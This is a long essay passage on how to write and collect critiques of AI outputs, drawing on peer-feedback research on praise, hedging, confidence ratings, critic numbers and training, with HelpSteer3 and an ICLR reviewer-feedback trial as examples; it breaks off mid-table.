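A project could measure the effect of each of the four parts separately. There are 16 ways to include or leave out a problem, a location, an explanation and a solution, and the version with none of them is just a request to revise. A researcher could give the same model the same flawed draft many times with each version, then have people who don't know which version the model received judge the revisions. Some parts would be hard to separate because they imply others. The solution "Change '12%' to '15%'", for example, also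 gives the location and, more or less, the problem.

### Rewriting a vague critique

Suppose a user writes that one person in 1,000 has a certain disease, that the test for it never misses a case, and that 5% of healthy people also test positive. The user has tested positive and wants to know how likely it is that they have the disease. A model answers:

> Your test never misses a case, so a positive result is worth taking seriously. Only 5% of healthy people test positive, so there is a 95% chance that you have the disease. A second test would help to confirm this.

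The correct figure is about 2%. Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive. About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so only one in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

The comment "This could be clearer" is useless at best. A reviser would probably shorten the sentences and keep the 95% figure, and a judge might take a point off for style. Because the comment would fit almost any answer, a critic model that learned to imitate it would learn almost nothing about this one.

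The critic could replace it with a better critique by writing one part at a time:

| Part added | Text |
|---|---|
| Problem | "The answer greatly overstates the chance that the user has the disease." |
| Location | "The mistake is in the second sentence, at '95% chance'." |
| Explanation | "The 5% is the share of healthy people who test positive, not the share of positive results that are false. Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones test positive and only one person has the disease." |
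| Solution | "Change '95%' to 'about 2%'." |

A comment that only names the problem probably gives a capable reviser most of what it needs, because the reviser can redo the calculation. It helps a judge less, because many people find this kind of question difficult and the judge may not yet be able to tell whether the critic or the model is right. The comment also gives a training process a definite claim about the answer, which someone can check before using it.

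Giving a problem's location adds little when the output is three sentences long, but it would save a lot of searching in a twenty-page report. It may matter more in training, because a developer who knows which words are at fault can penalize those words and not the sound sentences around them. CriticGPT's critiques quote the passage they refer to, so they can be linked to specific words.

The explanation helps the judge most, because the judge can now count the people and see that the critic is right. It also gives the reviser a reason to change the last sentence, since a second test would more likely rule out the disease than "confirm" it. For training, the explanation is the only part with a lesson that applies beyond this answer, because the same confusion between two percentages can arise with fraud alerts or spam filters.

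The solution saves the reviser a calculation, which a strong model hardly needs. It gives the judge a figure to compare with their own, but no further reason to believe it. A reviser that applied the solution literally would write, "Only 5% of healthy people test positive, so there is about a 2% chance that you have the disease." The number is now right, but it doesn't follow from the reason given. A developer who trained a model on this revision would be training it on a correct conclusion with a bad argument.

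For this answer, a judge most needs the explanation and a reviser most needs to know the problem. These priorities would change if the fault were a matter of taste or if fixing it required knowledge the reviser lacked. For example, a local doctor who knows that a clinic has stopped offering the second test should name its replacement, because the model could not work that out by reasoning.

### When the solution is wrong

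A mistake in a specific correction can do damage that a vague comment could not. Suppose the critic mistakenly writes "Change '95%' to '5%'" in an otherwise correct critique. A reviser that follows the instruction replaces one false number with another, and the new one looks more trustworthy because someone has apparently checked it. A judge who notices the mistake may dismiss the whole critique and approve the original answer.

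In classrooms, wrong comments seem fairly uncommon. Nelson and Schunn report that two experts agreed with over 92% of the history students' comments. The University of Pittsburgh guide also reports that classmates rarely make erroneous comments, and suggests that they tend to write about things they are confident of. Students also filter the comments they receive. *New research from Dr Schunn*, a page by Peerceptiv, which sells peer-review software, quotes a study of almost 2,000 comments in which students were much more likely to implement those of higher quality.

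A project that collects critiques of AI outputs may lose both safeguards. Critics who have to comment on every answer can't stick to subjects they know well, and a model told to apply a critique may apply its mistakes too. Nelson and Schunn raise a similar worry about inexperienced writers, who may implement any comment they understand because they don't trust their own judgment enough to reject it.

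*Self-Refine* (Madaan et al.) examined 35 cases in which a model's code or mathematical reasoning failed to improve after the model gave itself feedback. The feedback proposed an inappropriate fix in 61% of them and put the error in the wrong place in another 33%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. This is a small sample from an old model criticizing its own work, but it shows that bad feedback can make a revision fail even when the model is capable of revising well. The model sometimes recovered from flawed feedback, and about a third of the successful revisions followed feedback that was partly wrong.

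Including a proposed solution in a comment can lower the chance of a correct fix, even if the solution is usually right. Suppose that a reviser who knows the problem, its location and the explanation finds a correct fix 90% of the time, and that the critic's proposed solutions are right 80% of the time. If the reviser always follows the proposal, the success rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the reviser spots half of the wrong proposals and uses its own fix instead, which is still right 90% of the time, the success rate is 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9), or 89%, slightly lower than without the proposals.

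If the reviser always follows the proposal, a critic should add a solution only when it is more likely to be right than the fix the reviser would have found alone, which here means more than 90% likely. If the reviser catches half of the wrong proposals, the threshold falls to about 82%. A student advising a classmate who is stuck may often suggest a better fix than the classmate would find alone. An ordinary annotator is much less likely to improve on a strong model's own fix to its arithmetic or code, even after correctly spotting that something is wrong. This is a good reason to make the solution field optional, since critics who have to fill it in will sometimes guess.

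An explanation offers some protection because it lets the reviser check the solution. In the disease example, a careful reviser could see that one true case among 51 positive results is not 5%. Wu and Schunn report that Gielen and colleagues (2010) even found that explanations mattered more than accuracy for students' improvement. Relying on this with models would be rash, since a wrong solution can come with a convincing but wrong explanation.

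Where possible, the critic should test a solution before proposing it. For code, this can be as simple as making the change and running the program. A critic cannot test a research plan this way, so one who is sure of the fault but unsure of the fix would do better to describe what a good fix must achieve. For example, "The plan needs a way to tell whether the drug or the change in diet caused the improvement" leaves the reviser free to find a better design than the critic had in mind.

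## Praise, tone and expressions of doubt

Critics often put praise before criticism and hedge their advice with words like "maybe". Students seem slightly more willing to accept criticism when it comes with praise, but there is little evidence that praise leads to better revisions. They are less likely to follow hedged advice. But hedges matter to people who oversee AI systems, because a "maybe" could be their only sign that the critic is unsure.

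### Four kinds of positive comment

Suppose a model drafts a letter for a tenant whose heating has failed. The letter gives the dates of two earlier complaints, but it asks for a repair "soon" and sets no deadline. A critic could be positive about it in at least four ways:

| Kind of comment | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise of the person | "You are an excellent writer." |
| Praise of the work | "This is a clear, polite letter." |
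| Mitigating praise | "The letter is clear, but it needs a deadline for the repair." |
| Statement of what to keep | "Keep the dates of the earlier complaints, because the tenant may have to prove that the landlord knew." |

Only in the last example does the positive part tell a reviser what to do.

Praising the person can reduce motivation. Corpus and Lepper (2007) had 93 fourth- and fifth-graders work on puzzles, praised some of them, and then had them experience a failure. Afterwards, girls praised as people were less motivated, while girls praised for their results or methods were more motivated. Praise made little difference to boys. A girl who is told she is clever because she solved a puzzle may take a later failure as evidence that she isn't. But the study had only about a dozen girls and a dozen boys in each of its four conditions, and in a second study all three kinds of praise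 motivated preschool girls and boys.

Praise of the work seems to have little effect, good or bad. According to Nelson and Schunn, praise had an average effect of 0.09 in Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, compared with 0.41 for feedback in general. In Nelson and Schunn's own study of a history course, writers acted on 43% of a reviewer's criticisms on a given dimension, such as the logic of the argument, whether or not the reviewer had also praised something on that dimension.

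In Wu and Schunn's 2020 study of high-school essays, each additional praise-only comment was associated with 5% lower odds that the writer would act on a comment describing a problem (odds ratio 0.95), and 6% lower odds for a comment giving advice. The association is small for a single comment, but writers received about nine praise-only comments on average. Ten more would multiply the odds of acting on a problem comment by 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, which would lower a 50% chance of a change to 37%.

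Good essays attract praise and need fewer changes, which could explain some of this. Wu and Schunn controlled for the score that classmates gave the first draft, but those scores measure quality imperfectly (their correlation with expert scores was 0.65). A lot of praise may also lead writers to decide that the essay is good enough.

In an experiment reported in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, Lipnevich and Smith (2008) had 464 college students write an essay. Some got detailed feedback and some got none, and the researchers separately varied whether students also received a grade or praise. Detailed feedback was strongly related to improvement and worked best without a grade or praise, although Lipnevich and Smith describe the influence of grades and praise as complex.

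The case for general praise is even weaker in critiques of AI outputs, because writing it takes critics' time and a model has no obvious need for encouragement. If critics find it unnatural to leave praise out, the project can give them a separate field for it and hide that field from the reviser.

### Comments with a grade attached

An older experiment might look like further evidence against praise. Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, randomly assigned 12 fifth- and sixth-grade classes in Israel to receive comments on their work, grades, or both. The analysis covered 132 pupils with high or low marks at school. One task was to build as many words as possible from a set of letters, and the groups began with similar scores. By the third session they were far apart:

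| Feedback | High achievers | Low achievers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments only | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| Grades only | 16.5 | 8.6 |
| Grades and comments | 11.8 | 5.8 |

Grades seem to have drawn attention away from the comments. More than 90% of the pupils who got only a comment suggesting they write more long words did so, compared with 35% of those who also got a grade. When Butler asked pupils to recall their feedback, only 45% of those who had received both a grade and a comment could remember any part of the comment.

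Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately, so the results are less precise than they look. With four classes per condition, one unusually keen class could shift an average. The experiment also had no group that received only praise, so it can't show whether praise works. The successful comments themselves began with praise ("You thought of quite a few correct words"), followed by a hedged suggestion ("maybe it is possible to think of more short words").

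Critiques of AI outputs often include a grade too. Wang and colleagues told the HelpSteer3 annotators to begin with a fixed sentence rating the response from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Butler's explanation, that grades make pupils think about their ability, probably doesn't apply to a model that revises the response. A human judge might still read the rating and skim the reasons. It would be easy to guard against this by showing the rating after the comment, or by hiding it until the judge has reached a verdict.

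### Praise that softens a criticism

In Wu and Schunn's study, 47% of the comments that called for a change included mitigating praise. The odds that a writer would agree with a problem were 1.64 times as high when the comment included such praise. The difference in agreement rates is smaller than that ratio suggests, because writers agreed with 92% of the problems. If writers agreed with 90% of problems without the praise, for example, an odds ratio of 1.64 would mean they agreed with 94% with it.

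Such a small rise in agreement could hardly affect the number of changes writers make. If writers act on half of the problems they agree with, the study's odds ratio of 3.6 for agreement implies that they act on about 22% of those they don't agree with. Four extra agreements per 100 comments would then produce about one extra change. It is therefore unsurprising that Wu and Schunn found no significant link between mitigating praise and implementation, or that Nelson and Schunn found implementation rates in the history course of 53% for criticisms with a compliment and 55% for those without.

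A "feedback sandwich" puts a review's criticism between opening and closing praise. Wu and Schunn suspect that the advice to write reviews this way is mistaken and that reviewers should balance praise and criticism within each comment. Their results fit this suggestion but don't test it, because the researchers counted praise-only comments without comparing different ways of ordering them in a review.

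Softened criticism can also be hard to understand. Nelson and Schunn cite Hyland and Hyland (2001), who found that it confused college students who were learning English. The same could happen in a project whose critics and judges come from dozens of countries. There is much less evidence about rudeness, because only about 0.5% of the comments in the history course were insulting, and Nelson and Schunn left them out of their analysis.

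If the reader is a judge, greater agreement with a criticism isn't necessarily good. Wu and Schunn measured whether writers accepted a criticism, not whether it was right. A compliment could also make a judge more likely to accept a false criticism, perhaps because it makes the critic seem fair. Critiques for judges should therefore mention merits only when they affect the verdict.

### Wise feedback and what trust does

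Teachers can also make criticism more acceptable without praising the work. In wise feedback, the teacher criticizes the work frankly and tells the student that the criticism reflects high standards and a belief that the student can meet them. *The Mentor's Dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999), an early paper on the problem, examines critical feedback across the racial divide in America. A Black student who gets a harsh comment from a white teacher has to work out whether the essay or the teacher's prejudice prompted it. If it was prejudice, the comment contains little information about the essay, and revising may seem pointless. By mentioning high standards, the teacher gives the student another explanation for the harshness.

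*Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested the message on seventh-graders who had received critical feedback from their teacher. In one randomized experiment, it made students more likely to submit a revised essay, and in another it improved their final drafts. The effects were generally stronger among African American students than among White students. The trust explanation predicts this pattern, because White students have less reason to suspect racial bias.

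In *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, a conceptual replication at a university, Troy, Moua and Van Boekel (2024) randomly assigned 94 undergraduates to receive a wise message or not. They also drew on qualitative research and concluded more broadly that strong relationships are central to feedback. The study is too small to settle whether the message itself works. With two groups of 47, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.58 standard deviations, and a much lower chance of detecting the smaller effects one might expect from a sentence or two of encouragement.

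This mechanism seems mostly not to apply when a language model revises the work. The model doesn't have to decide whether the critic is prejudiced against it, and it normally produces a revision when asked. Encouragement could still affect the revision if the model imitates human reactions, as it might with insults, so a developer should compare revisions made with and without the wise message. If they are equally good, critics can leave the message out.

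Trust matters when the judge is human, but it should depend on the critic's accuracy on similar tasks rather than its tone. A student who distrusts a competent teacher loses good advice, so a message that restores trust is useful. But if a critic model is wrong a third of the time, a reassuring tone would do harm by hiding how unreliable the model is.

### Politeness and doubt in the same word

Hedging seems to make advice less effective. In Wu and Schunn's study, writers' odds of following hedged advice were 0.67 times their odds of following unhedged advice, which would lower a 50% chance to 40%. Hedges had no clear effect on comments that described a problem, except among the 720 that gave no advice, where the odds ratio was 0.62. That exception is weaker evidence because it comes from a follow-up analysis that Wu and Schunn ran to explain the lack of an overall effect.

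The history course is only weak evidence against this. Writers there acted on 54% of the criticisms that the reviewer had played down or phrased as a question, and 55% of the rest. But only 41 comments were softened in these ways, so the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, and a ten-point drop could easily have gone unnoticed.

Writers in Wu and Schunn's study were not significantly less likely to agree with a comment when it was hedged. Wu and Schunn suggest that hedging instead makes a classmate look less expert, and that adding a suggestion or solution may correct that impression. Butler's experiment provides some indirect support, because most pupils followed a suggestion that began with "maybe" when it came without a grade, and they had little reason to doubt the expertise of the adults running the experiment. But their task was also much easier than revising an essay.

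"Maybe" can mean several things. A critic who writes "Maybe add a deadline" about the tenant's letter may be certain that it needs one and want to be polite, or may not know whether such letters normally have one. Wu and Schunn's category also includes phrases such as "a little forced", which can mean that the fault is minor. They propose that teachers encourage students to read hedges as politeness. This would make students follow more advice, but it would be a bad rule for an overseer, who would then ignore real doubt.

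The lower rate of implementation also does not show that hedging harms the work. If 90% of a critic's firm suggestions are right but only 60% of the hedged ones are, it is sensible for a writer to follow fewer of the hedged ones. Wu and Schunn did not report how often hedged comments were right, so it is unclear whether their students missed good advice or avoided bad advice.

### A separate confidence rating

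A project can separate doubt from politeness by asking critics to write in plain sentences and give their confidence as a number. The number needs a precise meaning, because "How confident are you in this comment?" could refer to whether the fault exists, whether it matters or whether the proposed fix would work. For the letter, a critic might be 99% sure that it has no deadline, 80% sure that it needs one and 50% sure that 14 days is the right length. The most useful single question is probably "How likely is it that an expert would agree that this is a fault?", because the project can check the answer.

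To check it, experts review a sample of comments. If a critic is well calibrated, the experts should agree with about 70 of every 100 comments that the critic rated at 70%, give or take about nine by chance. A project that wants to reward honest ratings can use the Brier score, a penalty equal to (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the experts agree and 0 if they don't. A critic who really believes that the chance is 70% can expect these penalties:

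| Stated probability | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 |

Critics minimize their expected penalty by reporting how confident they actually are. Without a check like this, busy critics may choose 80% every time.

A number also lets the user of the critique set a threshold. If a wrong change does three times as much harm as a right change does good, a reviser should make only the changes that are more than 75% likely to be right. A reviser can't do this with "perhaps", because one critic may mean 30% by it and another 90%. Numbers also let a developer leave low-confidence comments out of the training data, or keep them without teaching the critic model to hedge by habit.

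The rating shouldn't replace an explanation of the doubt. "I couldn't open the second source, so I don't know whether 2019 is correct" shows a judge what to check, while "60%" does not. Judges may also look at the number and neglect the reasons, as Butler's pupils seem to have done with their grades. The critic could express the doubt in words, and the project could use the number only for filtering and for checking the critic.

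### When generated comments contain no criticism

Wang and colleagues trained a feedback model on the HelpSteer3 critiques and a second model to edit answers in response. They generated ten comments on each answer, removed any that called it "perfectly helpful", and passed up to three of the rest to the editing model. Many of these comments described the quality of the answer without offering constructive criticism. Wang and colleagues estimated that only about two were usable.

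To get more usable comments, the researchers generated larger batches and ranked the comments by how many of these five words they contained: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". They estimated that batches of 16, 32 and 64 comments yielded 4, 8 and 16 usable ones. Going from 2 usable comments to 16 raised the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 87.0 to 89.0.

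The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 85.5 to 88.7 and 87.5 to 90.3. This doesn't rule out a real gain, but the 2.0-point difference has a margin of error of about 2.1 if we treat the two scores as independent. The editing model received both more comments and better-selected ones, so it is unclear how much the ranking contributed.

Counting words is a crude way to find criticism. It misses "The second date is wrong", which contains none of the five words, and counts "The answer doesn't lack anything", which contains one. "But" and "however" often join a compliment to a criticism, so the ranking probably favours mitigated criticism over blunt criticism. The ranking may work well enough for choosing among comments a model has already written. It would be a mistake to use it as a target for training or for paying people, because critics could satisfy it by adding "however" to a description.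 Asking a person or a model whether the comment identifies something to change would be slower but harder to game.

### Merits worth recording, and answers with no fault

A reviser can damage the good parts of an answer while fixing the bad ones, as in the HelpSteer3 edit that cut a point about the local economy. A critic can reduce this risk by naming what the reviser should keep, particularly if it is close to the fault or looks unnecessary. In the tenant's letter, a reviser might delete the dates of the earlier complaints to make room for a deadline, so the critic should ask the reviser to keep them. General praise such as "The tone is good" is too vague to show the reviser what to keep.

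An instruction to keep a passage also protects any mistake in it, so the critic should check the dates before asking the reviser to keep them. Listing every merit would make the faults harder for the reviser to find, and a strong model can presumably leave most sound sentences alone if the instructions ask for small changes.

A judge needs to know about merits for a different reason. If a critique of two answers lists four small faults in the first and one serious fault in the second, a judge who counts faults may choose the wrong answer. A critic can prevent this by saying that only the first answer gets the main calculation right, which is praise but also evidence for the verdict.

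Critics also need a way to report that they found no fault. The students in Wu and Schunn's study had to write at least one comment, which could be praise, on each of eight dimensions. Wu and Schunn suspect that rules like this lead to more hedging, because reviewers have to comment on things they don't understand well. Requiring criticism would be worse. If 40 of every 100 answers have nothing worth fixing, critics who must always find a fault will write at least 40 nitpicks or false criticisms, and the presence of a criticism will no longer help a judge tell good answers from bad ones.

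An answer should also be left unrevised when the critique finds no fault in it. Wang and colleagues excluded HelpSteer3 answers that most annotators had rated "perfectly helpful" from human editing, since the editors could not meaningfully improve them. After its initial training, their editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback mentioned clear faults, so they trained it further and penalized unchanged copies. This fixed the problem, but a model trained this way may change even an excellent answer. The project therefore has to decide whether an answer needs editing before sending it to the model.

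"No fault found" is also the easiest thing for a lazy critic to write. A project can make it more informative by asking critics what they checked. A critic who has done the work can write "I recalculated the total and compared both dates with the source" in a few seconds, and a judge can then see which parts of the answer nobody has checked.

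## Choosing and preparing the people who write critiques

In one classroom experiment, comments from six students improved a paper more than comments from one expert. Preparing critics seems harder than choosing them. General training has done little to improve journal reviewers' work, although some reviewers will rewrite a vague comment after they get a note about it. Projects that collect critiques of AI outputs also have to handle disagreement among critics. If they keep only the critics who agree, they can lose the one person who found a serious fault.

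### One expert or several peers

In a research methods class at the University of Pittsburgh, Cho and Schunn (2007) matched 28 students on a test of basic writing skills and randomly assigned them to get comments from one expert, one classmate or six classmates. The expert had a PhD on the topic and had taught similar courses for eight years. The single classmate was the writer's most accurate reviewer, meaning the one whose marks were closest to the group's. Writers didn't know whether a student or an expert had reviewed their work. The expert also marked every first and final draft on a seven-point scale, without knowing who had received which comments.

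Papers improved by 0.85 points after comments from six classmates and by 0.17 after comments from one, but got worse by 0.89 after comments from the expert. Only the 1.74-point difference between six classmates and the expert was statistically significant. Its margin of error was about 1.4 points, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.1 points.

Cho and Schunn warn that the expert may have marked final drafts more strictly than first drafts. If so, the expert's comments may have helped a little after all. But stricter marking would have lowered the scores of all three groups, so it can't explain the gap between them. A bigger weakness is that six people write more comments than one, and no group heard from six experts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having more reviewers.

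Other studies have found something similar. Xiong, Litman and Schunn (2012), in *Natural Language Processing techniques for researching and improving peer feedback*, cite several, including Cho and MacArthur (2010), in which comments from a group of peers were at least as useful as a teacher's, especially when the reviewers had good rubrics and incentives.

Cho and Schunn's explanation is that novices can't use experts' advice because it relies on knowledge they don't have. This is much less likely to be a problem when a strong language model does the revising, since it can probably handle the expert's vocabulary, but it could easily be one for a human judge who knows less than the critic. If an expert writes "the controls don't address confounding by indication," the criticism may be right, but the judge may not understand it.

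Students reviewing each other's essays also have the advantage of knowing roughly what a good essay looks like. Laypeople reviewing a plan for an immunology experiment lack the equivalent knowledge, so six of them would probably all notice a clumsy paragraph but overlook a missing control group. For specialist work, a project needs critics who can find such faults, and it needs to check that the reader can follow their critiques.

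### How many critics to use

More critics find more faults, but with diminishing returns. If each critic has a 20% chance of noticing a particular hidden fault, and they work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 49% with three critics, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

Averaging several critics' marks also gives a more reliable result. If r is the reliability of one critic's marks, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of n critics' marks as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). Cho and Schunn, in *Finding an optimal balance between agreement and performance* (2018), estimated r at only 0.26 for 248 undergraduates who reviewed each other's work in psychology courses. At that value, averaging the marks of three critics gives a reliability of 0.51, four gives 0.58 and six gives 0.68. Cho and Schunn treat 0.60 as acceptable.

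But the students' papers did not keep improving as the number of critics rose. The number ranged from two to eight, mostly because some students failed to finish their reviews or hand in a paper. Improvement peaked at about six critics, and papers with seven or eight improved significantly less than papers with five. Cho and Schunn suspect that too many comments overwhelmed the writers. They ruled out the possibility that larger groups wrote less useful feedback by showing that writers with more critics also received more text that they rated as helpful.

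The peak of six is a rough estimate because only 23 students had eight critics, and the classmates who wrote the comments also rated the improvement. It also reflects people's limited attention, so it needn't hold for a language model, which can read 20 critiques at once. A model may still struggle if the critiques contradict each other. Human judges are more like the students, so a project could collect critiques from six or more people and give the judge a single merged list.

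### Whether agreement makes a comment right

Writers are more likely to act on a point when several critics raise it. Wu and Schunn, in *When peers agree, do students listen?* (2020), analysed 1,582 comments on higher-level matters that 107 students at six American high schools received from their classmates. They sorted the comments into detailed topics, such as missing evidence, and counted whether a writer had received one, two, or three or more comments on each topic. Two experts judged whether following each comment would improve the essay.

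Each step up in frequency multiplied the odds of a change by 2.14, after the researchers controlled for the comment's quality. A comment with a 50% chance of prompting a change when its topic came up once would have a 68% chance if the topic came up twice and an 82% chance if it came up three or more times.

Repetition worked for bad comments too. Students acted on 143 low-quality comments whose topic came up more than once. In 104 of these cases, a better comment addressed the same topic, so the students may have been following that one. In the other 39, the students had only low-quality advice on the topic.

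This would matter less if repeated comments were much better than the rest, but they were only slightly better. The experts rated 35% of comments as low quality when the topic came up once, 23% when it came up twice and 29% when it came up three or more times. Classmates use the same rubric and have had the same lessons, so they can make the same mistake. Two comments on the same topic can also give opposite advice and still count as repeats.

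The number of critics who raise a point is therefore a poor substitute for checking it. A researcher can easily test whether repetition also sways a language model by giving it the same wrong comment once, then three times in different words, and comparing how often it complies.

### Instructions, practice and model comments

The easiest way to try to improve critics is to tell them what to write, but this doesn't seem to work very well. Xiong and colleagues gave student reviewers detailed instructions, with on-screen prompts, to give the location of each problem and offer a solution. They report that this had minimal effect, though they give no figures. Students ignored the instructions, gave partial locations or offered "solutions" such as "fix that problem." Xiong and colleagues suggest that students either misunderstood the request or couldn't keep it in mind while also working out what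 was wrong with the paper.

Practice seems to help somewhat. Bryan, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Practicing Peer Feedback*, followed 80 health sciences students through four rounds of reviewing and coded 3,761 comments. The average review grew from 171 words in the first round to 237 in the second, then shrank to 186 by the fourth. The increase in comments on the development of ideas lasted longer, with reviewers making an average of 2.4 in the first round and about 3.6 in each later round.

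The researchers also tested model comments. In the spring classes, a teaching assistant commented on each paper first, and students could read those comments before writing their own. These students wrote 225 words per review, compared with 175 for students in the fall class, who had no assistant. In the spring, 18% of students' comments were about grammar and similar details, compared with 27% in the fall.

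This comparison has three problems. The students were in different semesters, so they may have differed in other ways. Nobody measured whether the longer reviews were more helpful. And the assistant had commented on the same papers, so students could repeat what they had read. An AI project should show its critics example comments on outputs they won't be reviewing. Otherwise the critics might repeat the examples, and their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence.

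The randomized evidence on training comes mostly from medical journals and is discouraging. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The result is imprecise, partly because the trials tested such different things. In some, reviewers only received the editor's rating of their review. A more ambitious one, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012), randomly assigned some new reviewers to discuss each of their first three reviews with a senior colleague.

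Another of the four trials, by Schroter and colleagues (2004), randomly assigned reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, reviewers who got the package wrote significantly better reviews, found more errors and rejected more manuscripts, but the improvement didn't last. The workshop didn't produce the same gain in quality.

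Most AI projects want training to help critics find more errors. The rise in rejections calls for caution, though, because trained reviewers could have become more accurate or just harsher. A project that trains critics to look for faults should therefore test them before and after training on some outputs that have none, and count their false criticisms. It should also repeat the training, since the benefit in the BMJ trial faded.

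### Feedback on a comment the critic has just written

In 2012, Xiong and colleagues proposed a different approach, in which software would check each comment as a student submitted it and prompt the student to add the problem's location or a solution if either was missing. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a similar idea with a language model, on a very large scale, at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025).

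The conference received 44,831 reviews, and the researchers randomly selected about half for feedback. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could post suggestions. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them. The system looked for vague comments, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to add criticisms of its own. Reviewers knew that the suggestions came from a model and were free to ignore them.

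Thakkar and colleagues found that one call to the model was not enough. In their final design, two copies of the model drafted suggestions separately, a third merged the lists, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking suggestions, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The suggestions then had to pass four automatic tests, one of which checked that they did more than restate the reviewer's comment. The process took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review.

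Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out selected reviews that got no suggestions, most of which were already well written. Even if none of those changed, the revision rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, still 13 percentage points above the control group. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about a fifth of those they received.

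The effect on the average review was small. Selected reviews grew by 21 words and control reviews by 7. Reviewers who made changes after getting suggestions added 80 words on average, and researchers who didn't know which version was which judged the new versions clearer and more informative. But these reviewers had chosen to revise, and people who revise without suggestions may also improve their reviews. The trial also didn't measure whether the papers got better or whether reviewers wrote better comments next time, so it supports using suggestions to fix a critique but doesn't show that they train people to write better ones.

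The contrast with the journal trials still suggests that specific advice may help reviewers more than a copy of an editor's rating, which only lets them know that a report was mediocre. Reviewers who are told that "not novel" needs a reference to earlier work know what to write next, and they get this advice while they can still change the comment.

A project that collects critiques of AI outputs could copy this design, but some of the suggestions would be risky. Asking a critic which sentence is wrong does little harm. Telling a critic that the answer already deals with the objection is riskier, because the feedback model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, and could lead the critic to drop a correct objection. In the safest version, the feedback model would comment only on how clear and specific the critique is. The project should also keep the critic's first draft,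 so that researchers can check whether any valid criticisms were removed.

### What critics learn from writing critiques

People who review other people's writing seem to become better writers. Lundstrom and Baker (2009) divided 91 students of English as a second language into givers and receivers of feedback. As Wu and Schunn describe the design, givers reviewed papers but got no comments and didn't revise, while receivers used comments to revise papers that other people had written. The givers' own writing improved more. But revising someone else's paper is an unusual way to receive feedback, and it may teach less than revising one's own.

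A second experiment shows that reviewing papers improves students' own writing more than only reading them does. Cho and MacArthur (2011) randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to review papers, read the same papers without commenting, or do neither. All of them then wrote a paper on a new topic, and the reviewers' papers were significantly better than those of both other groups.

The kind of comment may also matter. In *Beyond small gains*, Yang and Schunn (2026) used records from university courses to find six assignments in which students who wrote more feedback improved much more than their classmates on the next assignment, and six in which they improved only slightly more. They coded 599 comments of at least 50 words. Comments from the first six assignments averaged 1.56 specific points about content and 0.26 points about form, such as grammar or citation style. Comments from the other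 six averaged 1.07 and 0.56. Yang and Schunn caution that this is a correlation. They also deliberately picked extreme cases, which makes the difference look larger than it would across ordinary assignments.

These studies measured whether critics became better writers, but an AI project needs them to become better critics. The most relevant evidence is a study by Zong and colleagues (2021), as described by Bryan and colleagues. The more feedback students wrote in one round, the more helpful their feedback was in the next. This is also a correlation, and diligent students probably write more feedback and make it more helpful.

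The evidence favours keeping a smaller group of critics for longer over hiring thousands of people for a few tasks each. It also suggests giving new critics work that makes them think about substance, because someone who spends a month correcting punctuation may learn little about arguments. A project can easily test whether experience helps by giving new and experienced critics the same outputs and comparing what they find. It should also watch for fatigue, since the reviews in Bryan and colleagues' study got shorter after the second round.

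### How HelpSteer3 collected its critiques

The HelpSteer3 project chose breadth. Its published data include 81,642 responses. With at least three critiques for each, its 7,000 or so annotators wrote about 35 critiques apiece on average, if all of them worked on critiques. Wang and colleagues organized the work as follows:

1. They took prompts from conversations that users had shared, and had two different models answer each one.
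2. They recruited annotators through two outside companies. Annotators for science and coding tasks needed a relevant degree or experience as software engineers.
3. They assigned three to five annotators to each task. Each annotator looked at both responses before finalizing either critique, which was meant to stop them from being too harsh about minor faults.
4. Each critique opened with a verdict on a five-point scale of helpfulness and ran to between 50 and 250 words. Annotators could use the internet to check facts, but not language models.
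5. The researchers kept the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most. From the data for training a feedback model, they also dropped cases in which even those three disagreed widely.
6. Other annotators used the remaining critiques to edit the responses.

Several of these choices are sensible. Seeing two responses gives the critic something to compare each one with, but it may also make a bad answer look good beside a worse one. Expertise seems to have given critics more to say, as coding critiques averaged 519 characters and multilingual ones 339. Wang and colleagues suggest the lengths differed because programmers could point to concrete faults, while the multilingual prompts were mostly simple.

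The ban on language models keeps the critics' errors different from a model's, but it may be hard to enforce. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR in 2024 used language models to help draft their reviews.

### The critic who disagrees

Step 5 is the most questionable. Wang and colleagues adopted it because they inspected early critiques and found that annotators whose verdicts differed from the rest tended to be wrong. That is plausible, since careless annotators are more likely than careful ones to disagree with the others, but an annotator who has found something everyone else missed is also more likely to disagree.

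Take a user who asks a model to plan a day trip to an island on a Sunday. The plan is pleasant and well organized, and it ends with the 6 p.m. ferry home. On Sundays, the last ferry leaves at 4 p.m. Five annotators review the plan:

| Annotator | Verdict | Main comment |
|---|---|---|
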